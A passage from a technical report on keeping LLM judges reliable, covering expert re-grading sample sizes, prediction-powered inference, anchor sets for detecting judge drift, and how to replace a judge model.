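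Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of labels needed. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (2025) proposes a measure for organisations with few human labels, which combines how consistently the judge ranks outputs with how close its scores are to the human ones. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* derives a bound on the number of annotations needed to estimate an intraclass correlation and compares random sampling with seven other ways of choosing outputs.

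### Sample size and cost

Suppose agreement was 80% in the last round, and the evaluator wants to know if it has fallen to 70%. The usual design accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, known as 80% power. With the same number of outputs in both rounds, each round needs

*n* = 7.85 × [*a*₁(1 − *a*₁) + *a*₂(1 − *a*₂)] / (*a*₁ − *a*₂)²,

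where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two levels of agreement and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the chosen false-alarm rate and power. For a fall from 80% to 70%, this is 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 outputs per round. A fall to 75% takes about 1,090, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample.

At GDPval's average review time of 109 minutes, having one expert grade each output would take about 530 hours for 290 outputs and about 1,980 hours for 1,090. GDPval's own expert evaluation was larger. For the published results, Patwardhan and colleagues sampled each model three times on each of the 220 tasks and had three people grade each sample, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

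An evaluator can use a smaller sample by testing only for a fall in agreement, since a rise is no reason to act. This reduces the sample from 290 outputs to about 230. Comparing agreement with a fixed standard reduces it further, because noise from the previous round no longer affects the comparison. If the standard is 80% and the evaluator wants to detect a true level of 70%, a two-sided test needs about 137 outputs. The sample must be larger if it includes several outputs for the same task, since they provide less information than outputs for different tasks.

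The calculation is for raw agreement, which can stay high even when a judge stops catching errors. To detect a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 in *q*, the share of expert-rejected outputs that the judge also rejects, the evaluator needs about 290 expert-rejected outputs in each round. If a model succeeds 90% of the time, experts must grade about 2,900 outputs to find that many, which would take more than 5,000 hours at GDPval's pace. Most evaluators won't pay for this, but they can test only for large falls in *q* or pool outputs from several models of the same generation.

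Judge bias takes fewer expert grades to estimate. The stronger model in the earlier worked example has a success rate of 0.9, and its judge has *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.7. With 290 expert grades, an evaluator can estimate the judge's bias for this model to within about 4 points. For the difference in bias between two such models, with 290 grades each on separate samples, the margin is about 5.5 points. If the models are 3 points apart, even this many grades can't establish that the judge has ranked them correctly.

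### Prediction-powered inference

Instead of only checking the judge, an evaluator can use the expert grades to correct its scores. The most common method is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The judge grades a large number of outputs from one model, and experts grade a small random sample of outputs from the same model, which the judge also grades. Then

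corrected score = judge average on the large set + (expert average − judge average on the small sample).

Suppose the judge approves 75% of 5,000 outputs. On another 200 outputs, experts approve 182 (91%) and the judge approves 152 (76%). The judge's estimated bias is therefore 76 − 91 = −15 percentage points. Subtracting this bias from the judge's score on the 5,000 outputs gives a corrected score of 0.75 − (−0.15) = 0.90.

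PPI estimates the bias afresh for each model, so it still works when the judge treats a new model differently. Unlike the epidemiological formula that Lee and colleagues recommend, it doesn't need *p* and *q* from an earlier round, but it does require a set of expert grades for every new model.

On average the correction is exactly right, but it can be noisy, because the bias estimate comes from a small sample. A weak judge can even make the result *less* precise than ignoring the judge and averaging the expert grades. Dorner and colleagues describe a tuned version that prevents this by mixing the two estimates:

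tuned score = λ × corrected score + (1 − λ) × expert average.

The best λ is the covariance between the judge's and the experts' verdicts, divided by (1 + *n*/*N*) times the variance of the judge's verdicts, where *n* and *N* are the sizes of the small and the large set. If the judge's verdicts are uncorrelated with the experts', λ is zero and the tuned score is the expert average.

The table applies this to the earlier worked example, with 200 expert grades and 5,000 further outputs for each model. Standard errors are in points out of 100.

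| | Squared correlation between judge and experts | Standard error, experts alone | Standard error, plain PPI | Standard error, tuned PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.38 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Stronger model, error rates unchanged | 0.24 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Stronger model, more good work rejected | 0.12 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

The judge's 5,000 verdicts improve the estimate for the weaker model. For the stronger model, plain PPI gives a worse estimate than the expert grades alone, and tuned PPI gives one that is only slightly better.

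*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* compared the coverage of two sets of answers to 179 questions. The judge rated one set 10.0 points higher. PPI estimated the difference at 15.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +33.0. The interval was wide because experts had graded only two of the 88 questions on which the judge found no difference, and those two grades had to represent nearly half of the benchmark.

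*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) offers rules that prevent most such failures. The evaluator should draw the expert-graded outputs at random and use at least 15 of them. The software won't report anything with fewer, and a useful comparison of close models needs far more. The evaluator should tune the judge's prompt on separate data. If the evaluator adjusts the prompt after reading the disagreements, the judge will fit those outputs better than new ones, and PPI will underestimate the judge's errors. The evaluator can use outputs from a re-grading round to improve the judge afterwards, but can't then use them to test the improved version.

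Another approach, from *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accepts some bias to reduce noise. It keeps the judge's error rates within a range that the expert labels make plausible. This reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. A version that estimates separate error rates for outputs on which the judge is more or less confident had up to about 30% lower error than the strongest competing method. Gains were largest when there were few expert labels.

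### Why correction saves at most half of the expert labels

The squared correlation in the table limits what any unbiased correction can achieve. Dorner and colleagues measure the benefit as a sample efficiency factor. A factor of 1.5 means that 200 expert labels together with the judge are as precise as 300 labels alone. With ρ for the correlation between the judge's and the experts' pass/fail verdicts, their Theorem 5 shows that the factor is at most

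1 / (1 − ρ²).

Tuned PPI reaches this limit when the judge has graded enough outputs. No unbiased method can extract more from the same verdicts without modelling how the scores depend on the prompt. More judge verdicts don't raise the limit, which in the table is 1.60 for the weaker model, 1.32 for the stronger model with unchanged error rates and 1.14 when *p* has fallen.

Theorem 6, which concerns the newest models, states that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's agreement with experts is at least 50% but no higher than the graded model's success rate. By Corollary 7, the factor is then at most 2, so using the judge can save no more than half of the expert labels.

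A model that succeeds 90% of the time makes 10 errors per 100 outputs, and a judge that agrees with experts at most 90% of the time makes at least as many when grading them. To correct the judge's score, the evaluator has to estimate the difference between the number of outputs it wrongly passes and the number it wrongly fails. Because the judge's errors are at least as common as the model's, this takes nearly as much work as counting the model's errors directly.

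High agreement doesn't guarantee even the modest saving that the theorem permits. Suppose two judges each agree with experts on 90 of 100 outputs from that model. The first catches all the bad outputs but wrongly rejects 10 good ones, which gives a ρ² of 0.44 and a saving in labels by a factor of 1.8. The second approves everything, so its verdicts carry no information and save no labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any agreement rate from 50% up to just below 100%, a judge can have zero bias and still save no labels. The evaluator would also have to pay for expert labels to find out that the bias is zero.

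#### Tests on MMLU and MT-Bench

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor from real verdicts. On MMLU, they used the answers of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B to grade six models, from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The factor stayed below 2, often far below, except when the leading models of the day graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 graded the weaker Llama 3 70B, a case the theorem doesn't cover. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, the factor came close to 2 for some of the six models but never reached it.

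A judge that gives probabilities instead of pass or fail does somewhat better. When the score was the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each MMLU answer, the factor rose for every graded model. It slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Theorem 10 extends the limit to such scores for PPI. Other studies the paper reviews found gains in effective sample size that rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%.

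#### When the limit does not apply

The experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, but the theorem is a mathematical result, so it applies to today's judges wherever its condition holds. The condition often fails when checking an output is much easier than producing it, or when the judge has a reference answer or special training. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general limit. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the graded model, PPI can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could therefore cut the labels needed by up to three quarters.

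The limit also assumes that the evaluator draws outputs uniformly at random. Sampling separately from groups in which the judge is more and less reliable can do somewhat better, because the condition may fail within a group. But in tests by Dorner and colleagues, adding a judge to such a design still rarely saved more than half of the labels. A strong judge remains very useful to the many organisations that use smaller models to save money, because those models are well below its level.

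For the newest models, the evaluator should plan for about as many expert grades as they would need without a judge, or half as many at best. The same limit applies to any other biased grader, including crowd workers if they are less accurate than the graded model.

### What educational testing can teach

Testing organisations have scored essays by computer for decades, and they faced the question of how closely a machine must agree with human graders long before language models. The best-known answer is by Williamson, Xi and Breyer of the Educational Testing Service, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012). It sets these thresholds:

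- The quadratic-weighted kappa between machine and human scores, a form of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones, should be at least 0.70. So should the correlation.
- Neither figure should be more than 0.10 below the corresponding figure for two human graders.
- The average machine score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score, and within 0.10 for each subgroup of test takers.

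A correlation of 0.70 gives a ρ² of 0.49, so the machine accounts for about half of the variation in human scores. This happens to be almost exactly the maximum under Theorem 6 for a judge no more accurate than the graded model. Many judges of leading models will therefore miss the 0.70 threshold on pass/fail grades, even with a carefully written prompt. Range restriction makes the threshold even harder to reach, because the outputs of leading models vary far less in quality than student essays.

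The other two thresholds carry over better. Evaluators of language models already compare judge-human agreement with human-human agreement in much the same way. The subgroup rule, which checks that the machine treats speakers of different languages alike, can be used to check that the judge's bias is similar for each graded model. For pass/fail grades, 0.15 standard deviations is about 7.5 percentage points for a model that succeeds half the time and 4.5 for one that succeeds 90% of the time. Two leading models may be closer than that, so the threshold is too loose for ranking them.

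Testing organisations also check their human graders by having them rescore answers from earlier years. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress, which compares pupils' results over many years, does this to find out whether current graders are stricter than their predecessors, since greater strictness could be mistaken for a fall in pupils' ability. An evaluator can do the same by mixing outputs from the last round into the new batch without telling the experts which are old. A small set reveals only large changes. For example, with 60 old outputs and 12% of the grades changing at random, a shift of less than about 9 points would be hard to tell from noise.

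Researchers have begun to apply the field's other methods to language models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audits models' essay scores for severity, instability between versions and halo effects, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others.

### Deciding whether to keep the judge

An evaluator should write down the decision rules before seeing the results, to avoid explaining away a bad round. The first check is whether the experts agree well enough with each other. If their agreement is below the chosen minimum, the evaluator can't use the round to evaluate the judge, and should clarify the rubric and have the experts grade again.

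| Decision | Result of the round | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The judge's kappa with experts is at most 0.10 below human-human kappa, and its bias differs between graded models by clearly less than the smallest gap to be reported | Use the judge's scores until the next trigger |
| Correct | The bias differs too much between models, but ρ² is at least 0.2 for each of them | Report tuned PPI scores with intervals, based on new expert grades for every model |
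| Restrict | The judge meets one of the standards above for some tasks or capability levels but not for others | Use the judge only where it passed, and have experts grade the rest |
| Retire | ρ² is below 0.2 for the newest models, and a reference answer or better prompt doesn't help | Use expert grades alone, or validate a different judge from the beginning |

The 0.10 margin comes from essay scoring. The 0.2 limit comes from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which considers a judge below it not worth using. At that level, even the best correction saves only 20% of the expert labels. Both thresholds are starting points, and evaluators with more at stake should choose stricter ones. In the worked example, the judge with unchanged error rates has a ρ² of 0.24 on the stronger model and would need correction, while the judge whose *p* has fallen has a ρ² of 0.12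 and would have to be dropped.

When deciding whether to keep the judge, the evaluator should look at the whole confidence interval for agreement, because a round that finds no significant fall may have included too few outputs to detect one. With 290 outputs and 80% agreement, the interval runs from about 75% to 85%, so the judge meets a floor of 75% but not one of 78%.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) had four people and a judge score 168 images from eight experimental conditions. The judge was slightly stricter than the average human, but its bias didn't differ detectably between conditions. The paper therefore used the judge to measure differences between conditions, where a shared bias cancels out. This is sound in principle, but 21 images per condition are only enough to rule out fairly large differences in bias.

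Restricting a judge's use often makes sense when it still correctly ranks models of widely varying quality but can't separate the best ones. The judge can continue to screen out weak models and to test versions during development, while experts grade the few models at the top.

Evaluators will often want to repair a judge before giving it up. Kleinkop and colleagues found that repeated prompt optimisation could restore performance after they had deliberately shifted the stream of cases. But they warn that a prompt that fixes known failures can cause new ones in cases the judge used to handle well. A repaired judge therefore needs its own round of expert grading, on outputs that were not used in the repair.

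### What evaluators should disclose

Readers of an evaluation can judge these decisions only if the evaluator publishes the evidence. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard, developed with advice from 23 experts, for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, developers who use a model as a grader should describe the base model and any changes to it, explain the grading process and state whether they compared the automated grader with human graders or other automated graders. Developers who use human graders should report who the graders were, how they worked and how well they agreed.

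The standard covers the quality of the report, not of the evaluation, so a developer can satisfy it with a poor judge. Its summary checklist also has no item for when the comparison with humans took place or which models' outputs it used. A developer could truthfully report a comparison made two model generations ago, or a comparison with another language model that makes the same mistakes as the judge.

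To show that a judge still tracks experts, a report should give the date of the last re-grading round, the version of the judge, the graded models in the sample and how the evaluator drew the sample. It should also give *p*, *q* and judge bias for the newest models, with their intervals, and the decision rule in force before the round. STREAM asks developers to state what would falsify their conclusions about a model and whether they registered this in advance, and a report should do the same for its conclusions about a judge. If details of a test are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including that body's statement in the report.

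## Telling a changed judge from changed models

When agreement falls between two rounds of expert grading, the evaluator needs to know whether the judge itself has changed. The evaluator can check by keeping some old outputs and having the judge score them again.

### Anchor sets and their blind spot

An anchor set is a fixed collection of outputs with fixed expert grades, which the judge scores again at intervals. Each time, the evaluator compares the gap between the judge's scores and the experts' grades with the gap recorded at the start. Because the outputs and grades never change, only a change in the judge or random variation can move the gap. Suppose experts approved 50 of 100 anchors and the judge at first approved 54. If the judge approves only 45 of the same outputs six months later, newer graded models can't be the reason.

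The same property limits what the anchor set can detect. An unchanged judge will score the anchors the same even if it can no longer assess what newer models write. In the earlier example, the judge caught 70% of a weaker model's bad outputs and might catch only 25% of a stronger model's. If the anchors come from the weaker model, *q* on the anchors will stay at 0.70. Only a fresh sample of the newest models' outputs, newly graded by experts, will show the loss of tracking.

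*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found such losses in judges that had not changed. The researchers used three base models and three training methods to train nine judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem. The training answers came from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. All nine judges were less accurate on answers from newer models that solved 42% to 50%. An anchor set built from the older models' answers would not have shown this drop in accuracy.

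Such anchors can also fail to show that a new judge is better. When Singh and colleagues trained judges on the newer models' answers instead, accuracy on those answers rose by up to 7.6 percentage points, while accuracy on the older answers hardly changed. (These were small, specially trained judges, and a general-purpose judge may lose less when the graded models improve.)

An evaluator therefore needs both the anchor set and the fresh sample.

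| Anchor gap | Agreement on the fresh sample | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Still | Held | No sign of a problem |
| Moved | Held | The judge has changed but still matches experts on the newest outputs. Its new scores may not be comparable with its old ones |
| Still | Fell | The judge is probably the same and tracks the newer outputs less well, unless the experts have become stricter or agree less with each other |
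| Moved | Fell | The judge has changed, and the newer outputs may also be harder to judge. Running the old judge on the fresh sample can separate the two |

"Agreement" here means *p* and *q*, not raw agreement.

The average gap on the anchors can also stay the same even though the judge has changed. If the judge starts passing five more bad outputs and failing five more good ones, its approval rate doesn't change. The evaluator should therefore calculate *p* and *q* on the anchors too, which requires plenty of both good and bad outputs, and an even split works well. The anchor set doesn't have to resemble the usual mix of outputs, because the fresh sample already measures current agreement.

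### Li's two tests and the rule between them

Li turned the anchor set into an automatic check for AI products that a judge scores continuously. A falling score might mean that the product got worse or that the judge became harsher, and the company needs to know which before it withdraws an update.

1. A cheap judge scores every output, and a stronger and more expensive judge scores a random sample, 30% in the main set-up. The software combines the two by prediction-powered inference, with the strong judge taking the place of the experts. For each topic and criterion, it tests whether the average score has fallen more than 0.05 below its starting level on a scale from 0 to 1.
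2. After every fifth output, the strong judge scores one output drawn at random from 200 anchors with human ratings. A second test checks whether its average gap to those ratings has moved in either direction.
3. A rule compares the two alarms. If neither test raises one, nothing has changed. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the monitor does, or within a set number of outputs afterwards, the verdict is that the judge changed. If the monitor's alarm stands alone for that long, the verdict is that the product changed.

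The waiting period, which Li calls the guard window, is necessary because a harsher judge also lowers the scores that the monitor uses, so the monitor may raise its alarm first. If both alarms fall within the window, the rule attributes both to the judge, since the monitor's scores are no longer trustworthy.

The rule has a serious gap for comparing model generations. A "product changed" verdict means scores fell while the judge stayed the same, and Li assumes that an unchanged strong judge is right. A judge that rejects a new model's correct but unfamiliar work would produce the same verdict. If the judge instead misses the new model's subtler errors, scores rise, and the monitor raises no alarm because it detects only falling scores.

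### Why repeated testing raises false alarms

A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Repeating the test after every new score raises the chance of at least one false alarm. With 20 independent tests, that chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Tests on a moving window of recent scores share most of their data, so the risk keeps growing, but more slowly.

Li measured the effect on simulated streams of 1,200 outputs in which nothing changed, with about 240 anchor scores in each. A standard test, repeated at the 5% level after every anchor score, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams of chatbot answers and 67% of streams of summaries. When the judge did change partway through a stream of chatbot answers, the test raised the alarm before the change in 16 of 60 runs.

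A sequential test avoids this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole stream, however often anyone checks. Li's version works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at each anchor that the judge has become harsher. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who plays fair bets and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. If the gambler does reach 100, the judge has probably changed.

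In symbols, let *g* be the rescaled gap for one anchor,

*g* = (judge score − human rating + 1) / 2,

and let *g*₀ be its average at the start. Each anchor multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(*g*₀ − *g*),

where λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier anchors. A second gambler bets on a more lenient judge, with the sign reversed. For the chatbot answers, Li tested five criteria in both directions, which makes ten gamblers, and accepted a 10% overall risk of a false alarm. Each gambler could therefore have a 1% risk, hence the threshold of 100. Only two of the 60 streams without drift produced a false alarm.

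This makes the test slower to respond. If the judge becomes 0.15 points harsher, *g* falls by 0.075. With λ = 1 and no noise, wealth grows by 7.5% per anchor and reaches 100 after 64 anchors, or 320 outputs. Li's test took a median of 370 outputs to detect a real change of about this size. An older method, the Page–Hinkley test, also kept false alarms low once Li had calibrated it on extra streams without drift, but it missed most of the smaller changes.

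Most benchmark evaluators can use a simpler method because they grade models in a few large batches. They can have the judge score the whole anchor set once per batch and run one ordinary significance test. Comparing each anchor's new score with its old one removes the variation between anchors, which makes the test more sensitive. An evaluator who plans four checks a year can run each at the 1.25% level to keep the yearly risk of a false alarm to at most 5%.

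### Two real changes of judge

Li tried the method on two real changes. In one, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the older Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge and was 0.02 to 0.07 points more lenient on four of the five criteria. The anchor test caught the change in 60 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries, and it raised no alarm in the other ten. Detection depended heavily on the size of the anchor set. With 50 anchors and one anchor score per 20 outputs, the test caught the same change in only 4 of 60 runs.

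The rule never attributed a score change to the product in these runs, but the setup partly guaranteed that result, because a more lenient judge raises scores and the monitor detects only drops.

The other change was a harder test of the rule. Li kept the same judge but prompted it to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when in doubt. Scores fell by 0.04 to 0.15 points on four of the five criteria, enough to set off the monitor. With a guard window of 300 outputs, the rule correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the product in the other ten. With a window of 50, it was correct in 91 runs. On summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores further, the rule was correct in all 120 runs with the longer window.

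In half of the runs the product had also got worse, and Li counts "judge changed" as the correct verdict even then. Of the 110 successes, 53 came from these runs. A company that stopped investigating after such a verdict would miss a real fall in quality, so it has to measure the product again once it has a judge it trusts.

Too few anchors can be worse than none. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used the smaller anchor budget, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the monitor raised its alarm long before the anchor test did. Without anchors, the company would at least have known that either the judge or the product could have caused the alarm.

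The anchor test also pools all topics, so it could easily miss a change in the judge that affects only, say, answers containing code. If the standards for good work have changed since the experts graded the anchors, a change in the gap may mean only that the experts' grades are out of date. Li recommends having people regrade the anchors from time to time.

### Three ways a new judge can differ

Li's test detects a change in the average gap, but an evaluator also needs to know what kind of change took place. Zhang and Yang compared old and new versions of three open-weight judges on 348 machine-learning research proposals, drawn from conference submissions that human reviewers had already assessed. They used 48 of the proposals as anchors, including 12 sound ones and 12 with known flaws. They found a different problem with each upgrade.

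| Judge upgrade | What changed | Main evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | The scale shifted | About 0.3 standard deviations more lenient, on proposals of every quality | Convert old scores to the new scale |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | The order changed | 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals, 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third | Score the old outputs again, or keep the old judge |
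| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Discrimination collapsed | 93% of proposals received the same score | Do not use the new judge |

Gemma's average moved by 0.11 standard deviations over the wider pool of proposals, and the interval included zero. A test of the average gap could easily have missed the change in Gemma's scoring, because some scores became stricter and others more lenient, and these shifts largely cancelled out. No conversion of the old scores can correct for a change in ranking, since two proposals with the same old score may now receive different new ones.

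The Mistral judge failed when it had to turn its assessment into a number, but otherwise it still seemed to work. It wrote a different rationale for each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores, and on a set of code reviews the same judge discriminated normally. An evaluator therefore has to test the judge with the exact prompt and kind of task it will be used with.

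Some of the disagreement between two versions of a judge is noise. When Zhang and Yang had each Qwen judge score the proposals twice, 24% to 29% of its top 30% changed between runs, compared with 37% between the two versions. The 59% turnover reported earlier for the Mistral upgrade is uncertain. The old Mistral judge replaced 38% of its top group when it scored the same proposals twice. The new one gave so many tied scores that the turnover depends on the tie-breaking rule, and another calculation in the same paper puts it at about 34%.

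Even so, every upgrade that the researchers tested on the wider pool, including Qwen's, changed the order by more than noise would explain. A straight-line formula for converting Qwen's scores corrected most of the average shift when fitted to enough proposals, but it removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores moved. Conversion may be good enough for comparing models' average scores, provided the shift is the same for each model, but it is a poor basis for decisions about single outputs.

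Zhang and Yang propose checking for the three problems in order of severity:

- If more than half of the outputs get the same score, or the judge scores sound and flawed anchors less than 0.30 standard deviations apart, the evaluator should not use it.
- If the old and new judges' rankings agree less than each judge agrees with itself on a second run, the evaluator should score the old outputs again or keep the old judge.
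- If neither problem occurs but more than 10% of pass/fail decisions change, the evaluator should convert the old scores.

The researchers set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the thresholds are only starting points. If applied strictly, the second rule would also require Qwen's scores to be redone, although the researchers treat the Qwen upgrade mainly as a shift of scale.

Zhang and Yang found that about 24 anchors were enough to reach the right diagnosis for judges that still discriminated, as long as the set included both sound and flawed proposals. Li needed 200 to detect a small shift reliably. Zhang and Yang needed fewer because they asked a coarser question and compared the two judges on the same anchors.

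Anchors can also understate or overstate a shift. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, scores became 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but 0.73 stricter on the wider pool. The switch changed 12.5% of accept-or-reject decisions on the anchors and 33% on the pool. For Gemma, the anchors overstated the shift, which was 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.11 on the pool. An evaluator can use anchors to detect a change, but should measure its size on a random sample of the outputs the judge normally scores.

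### Upgrades do not reliably improve a judge

An evaluator might accept these disruptions if newer judges agreed better with people. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. It compared each judge with the next one in its series on three sets of paired answers with known preferences, making 18 comparisons.

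Only two comparisons showed a clear improvement after correction for the number of tests. Both were between Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B. Accuracy on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs, rose from 46% with the 1.7B model to 62% with the 4B model. No MiniMax release was clearly better than the one before it, and the differences were at most 2.2 percentage points. On PandaLM, a broader set, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge did no better than the smallest one (77% and 78%). No judge was the best on every dataset.

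These tests can't prove that successive MiniMax releases are interchangeable, because two judges with equal accuracy may be wrong about different answers, and those errors may favour different graded models. The results do show that a newer release still needs validation, and that an upgrade may help on some tasks but not others.

Yang and colleagues also point out that a score can change because of how the program reads the judge's reply. In one of their experiments, the program recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't find a verdict in the first round. If a new judge phrases its verdicts differently, this rule will make it look as if the judge has a new preference for A. They recommend reporting how many replies the program could read and what it did with the rest.

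### When the judge changes under the same name

So far the evaluator has known which judge was in use, but a model can change while its name stays the same. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, found a large change of this kind when testing how well language models tell real bibliography entries from fabricated ones. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026 and again in September, with the same model identifiers, prompt, settings and 1,119 entries. Because the entries and their labels were fixed, they served as a ready-made anchor set.

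In the table, *p* is the share of real entries that the model accepted and *q* the share of fabricated ones that it flagged.

| | *p*, May | *p*, September | *q*, May | *q*, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Both models flagged more real entries and more fabricated ones in September than in May. They had become better overall at telling the two apart, but Opus wrongly flagged 15.4% of the real entries, up from 7.2%. Opus led Sonnet by 0.3 points on F1, a common measure of accuracy, in May and trailed by 0.3 points in September.

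The drift was large enough to create a false finding. Kim and colleagues tested whether the models wrongly flag recent papers more often than older ones. Within the May run, each model's rate of wrong flags differed by less than one percentage point between the two groups. If the researchers had compared May's results on recent papers with September's results on older ones, Opus would have seemed 8 points better on recent papers.

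What changed is unclear, because most of the model names in the study were aliases, which a provider can point to a different version, and the researchers reached the Claude models through an intermediary. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) shows why the intermediary matters. A GPT-4o judge with a dated identifier gave opposite results in May and June 2026, which Liu attributes to a silent update by the provider. But the original result returned later in June when a different service supplied the same version, so the first service may well have caused the change.

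Even a fixed model version may not behave the same way indefinitely. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tracked a Claude model whose weights and configuration, according to its documentation, do not change under the same identifier. One component of the model's measured bias nevertheless halved, while a related component stayed the same. A single average could have hidden this change, which is another reason to check each criterion separately.

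Some hidden changes have little effect on the scores. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that a chat interface apparently served a different model or configuration under the name Sonnet 5 on six days in September 2026. The model gave a different training cutoff date on those days, but its scores barely moved. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) explains that most tests for identifying which model is answering look for a substituted model and typically miss a new configuration of the same one. Scoring anchors is more useful because it measures the behaviour that the evaluator relies on.

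An evaluator can prevent hidden updates to the judge by running an open-weight model on its own computers, with the weights, software and settings fixed. This does not help the judge assess stronger models.

Evaluators who use a commercial model as a judge will eventually have to replace it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) went back to four commercial models a year after they were tested for bias in September 2025. Two had been retired, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth still favoured founders from elite universities when it assessed start-ups, but the effect was about a fifth smaller. Providers gave between zero and six months' notice, so an evaluator may have little time to compare the old judge with its successor.

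### Replacing a judge

The old and new judges' scores form one continuous series only if the evaluator can show how the two sets of scores are related. The evaluator starts this work while the old judge is still available.

1. Save every output, along with the old judge's full replies, scores, prompt, settings, version and dates.
2. Have both judges score the same outputs, including the anchors and random samples from the newest models and at least one earlier generation. Each judge should score some of them twice, to show how much it disagrees with itself. Check that the software can read the new judge's replies.
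3. Look for collapsed discrimination, then for changes in order, then for a shift of scale. Measure the shift separately for each graded model, because a judge that becomes more lenient toward only one of them will change the ranking.
4. Have experts grade a fresh sample from the newest models, about as large as in an ordinary re-grading round, and a second sample from the previous generation. Compare both judges with the experts on *p*, *q* and judge bias. Close agreement between the judges is not enough, since they may share mistakes.
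5. Join the two series only if the new judge passes these checks. Report the overlapping scores and mark the date of the change on any chart.

Scoring the same outputs with both judges doesn't solve the problem without the expert grades from the fourth step. In an invented example, the old judge gave last year's models an average of 78, and the new judge scores those same outputs as well as outputs from this year's models.

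| | Last year's models | This year's models | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series joined without an overlap | 78 (old judge) | 80 (new judge) | 2 |
| New judge on both | 68 | 80 | 12 |
| Experts on both | 75 | 78 | 3 |

Joining the two series directly gives a gain of 2 points. On last year's outputs, which both judges graded, the new judge scores 10 points lower than the old one, and adjusting for this raises the apparent gain to 12. But the experts' scores rose by only 3. The new judge underrates last year's models by 7 points and overrates this year's by 2, a 9-point shift that would rarely arise by chance with about 300 expert grades per generation. The overlap corrects for the change of judge, but not for a judge that treats newer outputs differently.

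If the new judge passes, rescoring all the old outputs is usually better than converting their scores. A strong judge can score 10,000 short outputs for about $16 at the price Li gives. Conversion is mainly useful when the evaluator has kept the scores but not all of the outputs. It still requires some outputs that both judges have scored, and it is reasonable only if the shift in scores between judges is about the same for every graded model.

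If the old judge is no longer available, the evaluator can still have the new one score the saved outputs and compare the results with the saved scores. But the evaluator can't find out how the old judge would have scored the newest models. If agreement on those models is low, the evaluator won't know whether replacing the judge caused it or whether the old judge would have agreed with the experts just as little.

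## When experts disagree or are wrong

The methods described so far treat the expert's verdict as correct. But when a judge and the experts start to agree less, the experts may be the cause. They may disagree more with each other because outputs have become close in quality. They may also miss errors in work that takes hours to check, or reject work that is correct.

As the graded models improve, expert errors distort the results more, especially the true-negative rate *q*. Suppose a perfect judge grades 1,000 outputs from each of two models, and the experts catch every bad output but wrongly reject 4% of the good ones.

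| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 500 | 950 |
| Bad outputs | 500 | 50 |
| Good outputs that experts wrongly reject | 20 | 38 |
| Judge's measured *q* | 500 / 520 = 0.96 | 50 / 88 = 0.57 |

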